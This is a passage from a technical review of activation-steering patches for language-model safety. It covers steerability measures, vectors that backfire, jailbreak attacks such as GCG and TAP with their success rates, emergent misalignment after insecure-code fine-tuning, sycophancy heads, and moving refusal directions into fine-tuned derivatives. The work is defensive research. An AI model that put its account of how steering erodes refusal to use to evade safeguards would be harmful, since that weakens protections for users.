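The steering vector is an average of individual differences and may represent them poorly. If half of the differences point north and half point east, the average points north-east and matches neither. If the two halves point in opposite directions, they cancel and leave mostly noise. Adding the vector may then do nothing, or strengthen the behaviour on some inputs and weaken it on others.

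Braun measured this agreement as the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the final vector. Among the 36 behaviours, those with higher agreement tended to show larger effects and have fewer inputs on which steering backfired. For the behaviours hardest to steer, the differences were widely scattered, and some were at right angles to the vector.

How well the two sets of activations separate along the vector was also predictive. Braun's measure is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a set:

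d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the average components of the two sets along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. Suppose harmless requests average 1 and harmful ones average 5. If both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 4 and the sets barely overlap. If both are 4, d′ is 1 and many harmful requests have activations typical of harmless ones.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the test to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They measured steerability as how fast the model's preference between two answers shifts as the strength rises. Their best predictor of it was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two sets. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82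 within each model, and it stayed at 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset or the layer. In a simulation where they knew the true direction, the ratio closely tracked how well the vector had recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91), which may explain why it predicts steerability.

These measures take almost no extra compute because they use activations the developer has already recorded. But a correlation of 0.76 leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, and both studies tested multiple-choice answers, where a shift in preference may not change what the model writes. A low score is a good reason to rewrite the prompts or drop the patch, but a patch with a high score still needs to be tested.

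### Sharp directions

A vector can also fail because of how the later layers respond to it. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for directions along which a small change in the steering vector has a large and erratic effect. They defined a loss that is low when the model's first word signals the intended behaviour, such as the "I" that begins "I can't help with that", and estimated its curvature in different directions around the vector. The 15 directions with the greatest curvature, the "sharp" ones, contributed only 1–5% of the vector's squared length.

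Azizi and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four behaviours at three layers each, for 36 conditions in all. By their count, steering with the sharp part alone reversed the behaviour on 53–100% of inputs, depending on the condition. They counted an input as reversed if the intended first word was less likely than its opposite after steering, but didn't check which was more likely before, so the count may include inputs that steering didn't reverse. Random directions scored 60–86% in most conditions by the same count, and only 17 of the 36 results for sharp directions were above that range. The evidence is strongest for Llama-3.1-8B, where the sharp part of the refusal vector scored 100% at all three layers.

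The tests on full answers are more convincing. A vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. The cleaned vector, with the sharp part subtracted, raised it to between 88% and 98%. Reversing the original vector's sign worked less well, giving 68% at layer 10, compared with 98% for the cleaned vector. The cleaned vector beat the original in all 25 conditions tested, although each score came from just 50 answers and an automatic classifier. The classifier for refusals could be far off, since it measured the unsteered Mistral model's refusal rate at 12%, while a language model judge measured it at 52%.

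The procedure takes under two minutes per layer on one graphics card, so a developer can easily try it. Azizi and colleagues also suggest using the sharp share of a vector's squared length as a safety check before release. But that share was between 1% and 5% both for vectors that worked and for vectors that backfired, so it is hard to see where to set the threshold. Generating 50 answers with the patch on and 50 with it off would have exposed the faulty Qwen vector.

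### Effects on jailbreak resistance

A patch can succeed at its purpose and still make the model less safe. Li and colleagues steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They measured attack success on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a template, the change was usually under 15 points.

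The direction of a vector predicted its damage much better than the name of its trait did. Vectors that pointed partly against the model's refusal direction tended to raise attack success, and those that pointed partly along it tended to lower it. For one of the templates, cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in the five models with 7 billion parameters or more, but almost none in the 3-billion-parameter model. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector whose cosine similarity was 0.1 lower added about 12 more points of attack success per unit of strength. Vectors along the refusal direction can also do damage, since the one that Li and colleagues examined sharply increased false refusals.

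A developer with a patch for sycophancy can therefore get an early warning by computing the cosine between the patch vector and the refusal direction. Subtracting the vector's component along the refusal direction removed only about 15–25% of the change in attack success in the larger models. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers may rebuild the subtracted component.

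### Removing the harmful part

Two members of the same team found a better repair. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, learn which direction to remove instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. (They call the method CAST, but it has nothing to do with the conditional activation steering described earlier.) For a unit direction r, the repaired vector is

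v* = v − r(r·v)

rescaled to the length of v. An optimiser searches for the r that best preserves refusal of harmful prompts, subject to two limits. On prompts that bring out the intended behaviour, the output must stay close to what the original vector produces. On harmless prompts, refusal must not rise above the unsteered model's level. The quantity it minimises is

L_safety + λₑ(L_effect − εₑ) + λ_f(L_refusal − ε_f)

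The three L terms measure lost refusals, lost effect and added false refusals, and the two ε terms are the limits. After each step, the algorithm raises the weight λ on any limit that the current r breaks and lowers it on any limit that r meets with a margin. The developer sets the limits instead of balancing the three goals by hand.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness under seven attack scenarios. The table gives average attack success rates at strength 1.

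| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept 88% of the intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly exceeded the original effect on the other two models. The repair also held up against three kinds of attack not used in the optimisation. False refusals on borderline harmless requests were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's.

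Both limits were necessary. For the corrigibility vector on Llama-3.1-8B, dropping them lowered attack success to slightly below the unsteered level, but it also raised false refusals by 50 points and eliminated the intended effect. An optimiser or a developer tuning a patch only on harmful prompts can succeed by making the model refuse almost everything.

### Steering against over-refusal

Sometimes a model refuses too much, and the developer wants a patch that reduces refusal. Goyal and Daumé tried this on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, computing the vector in five ways. In the main experiment, every method also took account of harmful requests, which the model was still supposed to refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference-of-means vector looks like a good patch by the usual checks. With it, the model answered 92% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, up from 84%. The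 share of harmful requests that got a safe response fell from 97% to 93%, and accuracy on general tests hardly changed.

However, the share of safe responses to harmful requests preceded by jailbreak text fell from 55% to 27%. Jailbreak resistance dropped in all four models under all five methods, usually by 8 to 30 points. Part of the reason is that the activations for harmful requests with jailbreak text were close to those for harmless requests, so a vector that made the model more willing to answer harmless requests also made it more willing to answer these.

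Goyal and Daumé set the strength using a validation score that included no jailbreaks, so it could not penalise this damage. A developer can add some jailbreak prompts at that stage and keep different ones for the final test, but Goyal and Daumé warn that such tuning may not protect against new attacks. Li and Kasneci's repair might help, but they did not try it on a vector meant to reduce over-refusal, where the intended effect and the damage are hardest to separate.

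### Vectors taken from fine-tuned models

A developer can also compare two models instead of two sets of prompts. They fine-tune a copy on examples of the wanted behaviour, run the copy and the original on the same prompts, and average the difference in activations. The resulting vector also reflects everything else that the training changed, though the method is appealing if fine-tuning has already fixed the fault in one copy.

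Cao and colleagues found that patches derived from bad training data can have harmful side effects. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, averaged the resulting change in activations over 6,000 coding prompts, and added that average to the original models' activations to steer them. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests unrelated to code, Qwen3.5-27B gave answers that were both harmful and coherent 0% of the time originally, 20% after fine-tuning and 23% with steering. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rates were 2%, 22% and 58%. Steering produced a higher rate than fine-tuning in all six models. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate in Qwen3.5-27B.

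Cao and colleagues describe this as emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Their tests consist of direct harmful requests, so the results may largely reflect a loss of refusal, the same damage that Li and colleagues found. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause comparable increases, which suggests that the training data caused the problem. But a developer can't always tell that a dataset is bad, and a test confined to coding would have missed the harm. A patch made this way needs testing on harmful requests even if its purpose is unrelated to safety.

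## Applying a source model's direction to its fine-tuned derivatives

The simplest way to apply a patch to a fine-tuned derivative is to copy the vector unchanged. For some behaviours this works nearly as well as deriving a new vector, and for refusal the source model's direction can work better than the derivative's own. But the layer and strength usually have to be set again, and some transfers have no effect or make the derivative slightly worse.

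### Why a vector can be copied

Each number in a steering vector applies to a particular position in the source model's residual stream. If someone renumbered the 4,096 positions in Qwen3-8B's residual stream and rearranged every weight matrix to match, the model would give exactly the same answers, but a steering vector from the original would change the wrong positions. Separately trained models differ in at least this way, because nothing in training fixes what each position does. A fine-tune starts from the source model's finished weights, and further training is unlikely to renumber the positions, so each one does roughly what it did in the source model.

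Fine-tuning can still rotate a concept's direction. If the source model's direction d and the derivative's direction e are unit vectors with an angle θ between them, adding a·d to the derivative's activation moves it by a·cos θ along e, as intended, and by a·sin θ perpendicular to e. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four pretrained models with models trained from them and found that the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. The table shows how those two angles would affect a patch.

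| Angle θ | Push along e (cos θ) | Sideways push (sin θ) | Extra strength to compensate | Effect of a scaling edit (cos² θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | 0.96 | 0.29 | 5% | 0.91 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.57 | 22% | 0.67 |

If the source model's direction is 35° away from the derivative's own, a vector of length 10 along it moves the activation 8.2 units in the derivative's direction and 5.7 units perpendicular to it. Recovering the full 10 units takes 22% more strength. If damage to ordinary text grows with the square of the strength, as it does for small pushes, damage rises by about 49%. The perpendicular movement also grows, to 7 units. Whether it does any harm depends on which other concepts lie in that direction, which can't be determined from the angle.

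Rotation weakens scaling edits more than it weakens added vectors. A scaling edit measures the activation's component along d, then adds a multiple of that component along d. If the recipient's signal lies along e, at an angle θ to d, the rotation multiplies the effect of each step by cos θ, so the edit makes only cos² θ of the intended change. At 35°, an edit meant to remove a component completely would leave about a third of it.

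### Why probe accuracy barely fell

Tsatsos studied probes, linear classifiers that read a model's activations. For each pretrained model, Tsatsos trained a probe on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, then applied it unchanged to two of the model's derivatives. One was the developer's own instruction-tuned model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the pretrained model on 800,000 samples from its larger model R1.

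The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

| Pretrained model | AUC there | Distilled successor: angle, AUC | Instruction-tuned successor: angle, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9°, 0.875 | 33.6°, 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1°, 0.897 | 24.2°, 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2°, 0.903 | 17.4°, 0.926 |
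| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5°, 0.942 | 17.1°, 0.938 |

The largest loss was 0.011, despite rotations of up to 35°. On a second set of prompts, which Tsatsos never used for training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

The arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose the safe and unsafe activations form two round clouds of equal size. Turning the direction by θ shrinks the gap between the clouds, as the old probe sees it, to cos θ of its former size and leaves their spread alone. At 35° the probe keeps 82% of the separation. AUC depends on the separation d′ (the gap divided by the spread) through

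AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which flattens out near 1. A probe trained directly on the distilled Llama model scored 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. Cutting that to 82% gives 1.71, and an AUC of 0.886. So even the full cost of a 35° rotation would be only about 0.04, and the old probe actually did a little better than that, at 0.897.

The successors' activations were also slightly easier to separate than the pretrained models', which made up for some of the loss. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Tsatsos suggests that some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. That pattern was found in four models and didn't appear consistently in the instruction-tuned ones.

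The direction for harmful requests is not especially fragile. Distillation turned it about as much as it turned 38 control directions, which Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt was longer than the median. How far a direction turned did not predict which probes would lose accuracy.

The size of the rotation depends on the training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that the direction hardly changed in models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, with a cosine of at least 0.999 between the old and new directions. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports an average rotation of 54.4° after fine-tuning on harmful coding data, or 20.4° with a defence applied during training. At 54.4°, an added vector keeps 58% of its intended push and a scaling edit only 34%. Angles from different experiments are only roughly comparable because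 they depend on how one scales the coordinates.

### Reading a direction and changing behaviour with it

Tsatsos did not test behaviour, so these results show only whether the direction carries over. A probe measures only one component of the activation. An edit changes the whole activation, including the parts the probe ignores, and its effect depends on how the later layers respond.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether directions transfer between a pretrained model and the assistant made from it by post-training. They used models mainly from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. The direction separating true statements from false ones was much the same before and after post-training, and they could use one model's direction to intervene on the other. The refusal direction changed much more. The assistant's refusal direction worked on the pretrained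 model, but the pretrained model's had little effect on the assistant.

Both sets of experiments include transfer from Llama-3.1-8B to its instruction-tuned version. Tsatsos's probe for harmful requests worked slightly better after the transfer, while Du and colleagues' refusal direction did not carry over. The experiments used different prompts, so they weren't testing exactly the same direction. Still, a plausible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to recognise harmful requests and post-training connects that recognition to refusal. A provider who wants to ship a refusal patch should therefore derive it from the model after post-training.

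A patch with a switch, such as conditional activation steering, needs its threshold set again on each derivative, even if the direction still separates unsafe prompts from safe ones. A good AUC doesn't rule out this problem, because AUC measures only whether unsafe prompts score higher than safe ones. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the pretrained models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models at the same threshold.

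### SPECTRA: writing the source model's refusal direction into a derivative

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a shared refusal patch in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. Their method, SPECTRA, takes a chat model's refusal direction and writes it into the weights of models that other people have fine-tuned from that chat model. They used it on public medical, law and finance versions of Llama-2-7B-chat and public medical and finance versions of Gemma-2-9B-it.

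The method edits the matrices through which attention and the feed-forward block write to the residual stream, at one layer. Let W be one of these matrices in the derivative. Chhabra and colleagues run the derivative on harmful prompts and collect W's inputs as the columns of a matrix X. They then take the singular value decomposition of the outputs WX, which lists the directions in which those outputs are largest, and keep the top ρ of them as the columns of a matrix U. The product Π = UUᵀ projects any vector onto the space that these directions span. With r as the source model's refusal direction and α as the strength, the new matrix is

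W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

To see what this does to an activation, let x be an input to the matrix and h = Wx its original output. Then

W′x = Wx + α r rᵀ Π Wx = h + β r, where β = α rᵀ Π h

The edit adds the refusal direction with a strength β that depends on the input. Chhabra and colleagues call this conditional steering, because β should be large when the output resembles those for harmful prompts and close to zero otherwise. The edit needs no hook or threshold. Without Π, the formula is the ordinary scaling edit, which increases whatever the matrix already writes along r.

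The proof holds for any projection Π, so it doesn't show that harmless prompts are safe from the edit. That depends on how selective Π is, and Π is not very narrow. For Llama-2, Chhabra and colleagues kept 2,096 or 3,096 of 4,096 dimensions, and a space that large would contain half to three quarters of a random vector's squared length. Their evidence for selectivity is that, in the medical Llama-2 model, the edit responded much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones at the last token of the prompt, which determines the first word of the answer.

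Anyone reusing the method also needs to know the length of r. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish r from its unit-length version, and their formula uses r. If r had length one, their setting of α = 0.01 for Gemma-2 would strengthen one layer's attention output along r by about 1%. So small a change seems very unlikely to produce the results below. r probably keeps its original length, which multiplies the effective strength by that length squared.

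### Whose direction, and at which layer

Fine-tuning had moved the layer where the refusal direction was easiest to find from layer 14 in the source model to layer 13 in the medical Llama-2 model. Chhabra and colleagues tried both models' directions at both layers, using the scaling edit without Π. The table shows how often two attacks succeeded. Adversarial decoding changes the model's sampling settings, and GCG searches for a string of characters that, when added to a request, stops the model from refusing it.

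| Direction | Layer | Adversarial decoding | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 18.4% | 31% |
| Source model's | 13 | 10.8% | 4% |
| Source model's | 14 | 11.6% | 20% |
| Derivative's own | 13 | 16.4% | 25% |
| Derivative's own | 14 | 18.6% | 27% |

The source model's direction did better than the derivative's own direction at both layers, and moving it by one layer changed GCG's success rate from 20% to 4%. When the attacker kept the usual chat template, adversarial decoding succeeded only 1.4% of the time without an edit and slightly more often with each of the edits.

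To find out why the source direction worked better, Chhabra and colleagues ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through both models. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts were less well separated in the derivative than in the source model, along both models' directions. Layer 13 also wrote about a quarter less along each direction. Almost none of this drop came from changes to the layer's own weights, so the signal from earlier layers must have been weaker. The drop doesn't explain why the source direction worked better, because it was about the same for both directions. They differed in how selectively the edit acted on harmful prompts, which was strongly with the source direction and only weakly with the derivative's.

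This result comes from one derivative, and all of the edits used the same α. If the two directions had different lengths, one edit was stronger than the other, which may explain part of the source direction's advantage. But the diagnosis is consistent with the case for scaling, because the signal is still there and has become too weak.

The alternative is to derive a new direction on the damaged model. *COSMIC* (2025) describes this for five weakly aligned models, including two that the open-model community had fine-tuned to comply with everything. Adding back each model's own refusal direction lowered attack success by 10–20% with little effect on false refusals, so some refusal signal can survive deliberate training against it. Nobody tried the source model's direction on the same five models, which would have been the useful comparison.

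### How well SPECTRA worked

The next table gives attack success rates before and after applying the full method. GPTFuzz mutates known jailbreak templates, and TAP uses a second language model to refine its prompts. The last column covers harmful requests from the derivative's own field.

| Derivative | GCG | Adversarial decoding | GPTFuzz | TAP | Own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 medical | 31 → 6% | 18.4 → 9.6% | 8.8 → 0% | 22 → 0% | 28.8 → 11.6% |
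| Llama-2 law | 66 → 43% | 29.6 → 23.2% | 15 → 13% | 58 → 0% | 17 → 6.5% |
| Llama-2 finance | 62 → 47% | 29 → 29% | 7.8 → 7.8% | 28 → 0% | 8.5 → 7.1% |
| Gemma-2 medical | 36 → 0% | 9.4 → 5.6% | 68.6 → 7% | 36 → 0% | 20 → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2 finance | 66 → 1% | 49.2 → 16% | 64.7 → 0% | 8 → 10% | 71.8 → 7.0% |

The Gemma-2 results are excellent except for TAP on the finance model, where the rise from 8% to 10% could be chance. The Llama-2 finance model improved much less. Adversarial decoding and GPTFuzz worked exactly as often as before, GCG still succeeded nearly half the time, and the improvement on financial requests was only two prompts out of 142. The GCG figures are a fair test because Chhabra and colleagues reran the search on the patched models instead of reusing old attack strings.

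They also tried 100 harmful requests without any attack. The three Llama-2 derivatives already refused all of them, so the patch improved only their resistance to attack. Only the Gemma-2 finance model had a serious problem with plain requests, and its compliance rate fell from 21% to zero. The results don't include the original chat models, so we can't tell how much of the lost resistance the patch restored.

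The patches did little damage to other abilities. On five general tests, the scores of four of the derivatives changed by between −2.5 and +3.5 points. The Gemma-2 finance model lost 5 points on yes/no reading questions and 3.5 on a test of logical inference, but its safety also improved the most. Scores in the derivatives' own fields changed by between −2.2 and +3.3 points, with no change in the medical scores.

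A test of long conversations gave less consistent results. On the part that checks whether a model remembers earlier instructions, the Gemma-2 finance model fell from 29% to 13%, while the Gemma-2 medical model rose from 10% to 24%. Scores moved in both directions across the five derivatives, and all the models scored poorly to begin with, so this could be noise or damage that short questions don't reveal.

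To measure false refusals, Chhabra and colleagues gave each model 1,000 ordinary instructions before and after patching. SPECTRA raised the refusal rate by 0.2 points on average and 1.3 at worst. Plain activation addition raised it by 94 points, so the models refused almost everything. Conditional activation steering raised it by 62 points, and three methods that change the weights raised it by 7.5 to 20 points.

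I would be cautious about the size of that gap. In the experiments that introduced conditional steering, false refusals on ordinary instructions rose by less than 2 points, so a rise of 62 points here suggests that the steering was always on. Chhabra and colleagues also don't report attack success for the competing methods, so weaker settings might have given a much better balance between blocking attacks and answering ordinary instructions. The test used only ordinary instructions and included nothing like PatchBench's harmless neighbours, on which other selective edits had problems.

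### Exchanging reasoning vectors within a family

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) test copying beyond refusal, using vectors for mathematical reasoning. They freeze a model's weights and train one steering vector per layer by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. They then add the vectors from this model, the donor, to another model of the same shape.

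They report each result as a share of what the recipient gains from its own vectors:

share = (score with donor's vectors − score without vectors) / (score with own vectors − score without vectors)

A share of 1 means the borrowed vectors work as well as the recipient's own, 0 means they have no effect, and a negative share means they hurt. In the table, "base" is the pretrained model, and each row lists the donor first. Llama has no math version.

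| Donor → recipient | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Base → Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Instruct → base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Math → base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct → Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math → Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Vectors from a pretrained model kept 0.94, 0.55 and 0.74 of the gain on its instruction-tuned version. They kept only about a third on the math models, which Qwen made from the same pretrained models with extensive further training on mathematics. Vectors transferred between a math model and an instruction-tuned model derived from the same pretrained model kept the least, 0.06 on average. For a patch meant to be shared across derivatives, it may therefore be better to derive it from their common ancestor than from one of the derivatives, as long as the ancestor has the behaviour in question.

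The shares can mislead without the raw scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 35.8% on six maths benchmarks with no vectors and 38.9% with its own, a gain of only about 3 points. The math model's vectors lowered its average to 34.8%, so the share of −0.34 is a loss of about one point. The share of 0.55 from the base model's vectors is a gain of 1.7 points. The share of 0.94 on the smaller Instruct model is a gain of nearly 10 points, from 13.4% to 23.2%.

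The Llama result depends on the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds the user's question, even though the template is separate from the model's weights. When Sinii and colleagues ran the Instruct model with the base model's template, the base vectors raised its score from 3.3% to 17.0%. With another template, the base vectors barely changed the score (11.8% without them and 11.7% with them), although the Instruct model's own vectors raised it to 26.1%.

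Part of the explanation may be that these vectors change how an answer begins as well as how the model reasons. When Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector mostly made the model more likely to open with the word "To". Just putting "To" at the start of the answer gave about three quarters of the vector's benefit. A vector that works by supplying a good opening would do little to improve a recipient model whose template already produces one.

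The reasoning vectors transferred better from the pretrained model to the assistant than the other way, while Du and colleagues found the opposite for refusal. Both results make sense if pretraining supplies most of the mathematical skill and post-training supplies most of the refusal, because the vectors would then transfer better from the model closer to the stage where the behaviour was learned.

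Post-training also strengthens instruction-following, and an early experiment with this behaviour gave a similar result. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) computed vectors for format instructions, such as answering in lower case, by comparing activations with and without the instruction in the prompt. They took vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the pretrained versions. The pretrained models followed the formats more often, and on the 2B model the transferred vectors worked better than vectors computed on the model itself. Stolfo and colleagues presented this as the first case of a transferred vector outperforming a model's own. A vector for brevity also transferred to the 9B model, whose answers became shorter as the strength increased. However, these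 vectors went from a fine-tuned model to its source, whereas patching a derivative requires the reverse.

### Setting the layer and strength again

Sinii and colleagues copied their vectors without adjusting them, so some of the weaker shares might improve at a different strength. Chhabra and colleagues tuned everything except the direction, and the table shows the settings they used.

| Derivative | Layer edited (source model's layer) | α, attention | α, feed-forward | Dimensions kept in attention |
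|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 medical | 13 (14) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 2,096 |
| Llama-2 law | 12 (14) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 3,096 |
| Llama-2 finance | 12 (14) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2,096 |
| Gemma-2 medical | 21 (31) | 0.01 | 0 | 1,048 |
| Gemma-2 finance | 31 (31) | 0.01 | 0 | 1,048 |

They describe this as mild tuning, but it means a provider could not have expected these results from sending out one file with one set of numbers. To find the layer, they repeated the whole search for a refusal direction on each derivative, then kept the layer and discarded the direction. Whoever applies the patch therefore needs harmful and harmless prompts, access to the derivative's activations, and a way to score attacks. This is still far less work than retraining, but most of the saving comes from avoiding training, and only a little from already having the vector.

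Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, show that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can have different refusal directions. They used three methods to train the pretrained models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests: imitating good answers, imitating answers with written reasoning about safety, and learning from pairs of better and worse answers. In all three families, each method moved the refusal direction away from the pretrained model's and from those of the other two methods. The models trained on written reasoning had refusal directions furthest from those of the other two methods.

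The best layers to steer also differed between fine-tuned versions. For Gemma-2-9B trained with written reasoning, the gap between harmful and harmless activations, relative to their size, was greatest at layers 22 to 26. Steering there lowered attack success by 18.8 points. For the version trained on plain answers, the gap was greatest at layers 27 to 31, and steering there lowered attack success by 8 points.

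In both versions, these layers worked better than the ones that had the largest causal effect on refusal when Nguyen and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. The same was true of Qwen3-8B trained on plain answers, where the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. This suggests choosing a layer on a new derivative by measuring the gap at every layer, which takes only a few hundred prompts, and trying the patch where the gap is widest. The patched model still needs to be tested for general ability, because in Qwen3-8B the more effective layers were also the ones where steering ruined performance on knowledge questions.

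Tolerance for edit strength varied at least as much. Gemma-2-9B answered knowledge questions about as well at strength 20 as with no edit. Llama-3.1-8B was already failing at strength 5, where accuracy fell from 35.5% to 16.5% in the version trained on plain answers and from 31.5% to 24.5% in the version trained with written reasoning. At strength 10, two of the three Llama versions scored zero. Random guessing on these four-choice questions would give 25%, so a score of zero means the models had stopped giving usable answers. Nguyen and colleagues didn't move directions between siblings, so none of this variation comes from a poor match between donor and recipient. A copied vector would be affected by the same differences in tolerance, and also by the rotation of the direction between models.

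When a copied vector fails, a developer should check whether the recipient's own vector works at the same layer before blaming the transfer. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) describes copying sentiment vectors between models fine-tuned separately from one base. At two of the three layers tried, even the recipient's own vector had no clear effect in the intended direction in any of 18 pairs. Copying could not be meaningfully tested at those layers, so the reported transfer figures cover only the third.

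All the behavioural tests of copied vectors used models of 9 billion parameters or fewer, from families released in 2024 or earlier. Tsatsos's probes worked on models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the separation between harmful and harmless requests probably survives fine-tuning in larger models too. No one has tested whether a copied refusal direction changes what those larger models do. A provider with a current 27-billion-parameter model and thousands of derivatives would need to try the patch on a handful of them first.

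## Carrying component edits to derivatives

A patch that reweights attention heads lists their positions in the network, such as head 6 of layer 15, with a scaling factor for each. The rotation that weakens a copied vector matters less here, because the factor scales whatever the head outputs. But the patch works only if each listed head does the same job in the derivative as in the source model, and about as strongly. Fine-tuning starts from the source model's heads, and most of the evidence suggests that the important ones keep their roles but often change in strength.

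### Cross-model activation patching

One way to compare a component in two related models is to copy its output from one to the other while they run. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced this as cross-model activation patching. The method runs one model, the donor, on a prompt and records the output of one attention head. It then runs the other model, the recipient, on the same prompt, replaces the same head's output with the recorded one, and lets the later layers run as usual. The change in the recipient's answers, measured over many prompts, shows how much the copied output matters.

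The recorded output reflects everything the donor computed in earlier layers. If copying it improves the recipient, the head carries a useful signal that the recipient's later layers can use, but the head's own weights may not be faulty.

Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, the ability to complete a text such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q. Box F contains the". They found 72 of Llama-7B's 1,024 attention heads that could do the whole task, then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. To isolate the 72 heads, they replaced the output of each remaining head with that head's average output.

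| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same size scored 1% or less. The original list of 72 heads was correct for the arithmetic models but incomplete. A new search in each model found 175 heads, roughly those 72 and about a hundred more. Copying the outputs of the answer-fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its performance to that of the fine-tuned model.

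### Heads for sycophancy and safety

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reported that models fine-tuned from one base also share heads that matter for safety. The more detailed recent evidence is about sycophancy.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, came closest to testing a list of attention heads that someone might distribute as a patch. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and found eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it abandon correct answers. They then fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples containing no hints, which was enough to make it follow hints in chat format. Resetting the same eight heads undid 54–73% of the changed answers in the resulting models, while resetting random heads undid at most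 3%. In models tuned on code examples instead, resetting the eight heads undid 37–58%.

So the list of heads carried over from one fine-tune to its siblings, but the researchers took the outputs they put into those heads from the same recipient answering the same question without the hint. To do the same, a deployer would have to know which part of the user's message was the hint and run the model again without it.

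Even when the same heads matter in both models, the right scaling factor may differ. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying et al., 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. Seven of the ten heads that did most to carry a user's stated opinion were the same in both versions. But the tuned model's top ten heads had more than twice the effect there that they had in the pretrained model (0.116 against 0.051, on a scale where 1 means that resetting the head fully restores the original answer). If a head's effect is proportional to its output, scaling these heads by 0.44 would bring their effect in the tuned model down to the pretrained level. Applying the same factor to the pretrained model would more than halve an effect already at that level.

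Chen, Ying and colleagues also tried a fixed factor of zero on the tuned model itself. Switching off a single opinion head raised accuracy by up to 44 points on questions with a misleading opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points on the same questions without one. So a fixed factor can work on the model in which the heads were found. But it may miss a closely related fault, because only four of the ten most important heads were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" instead of giving an opinion.

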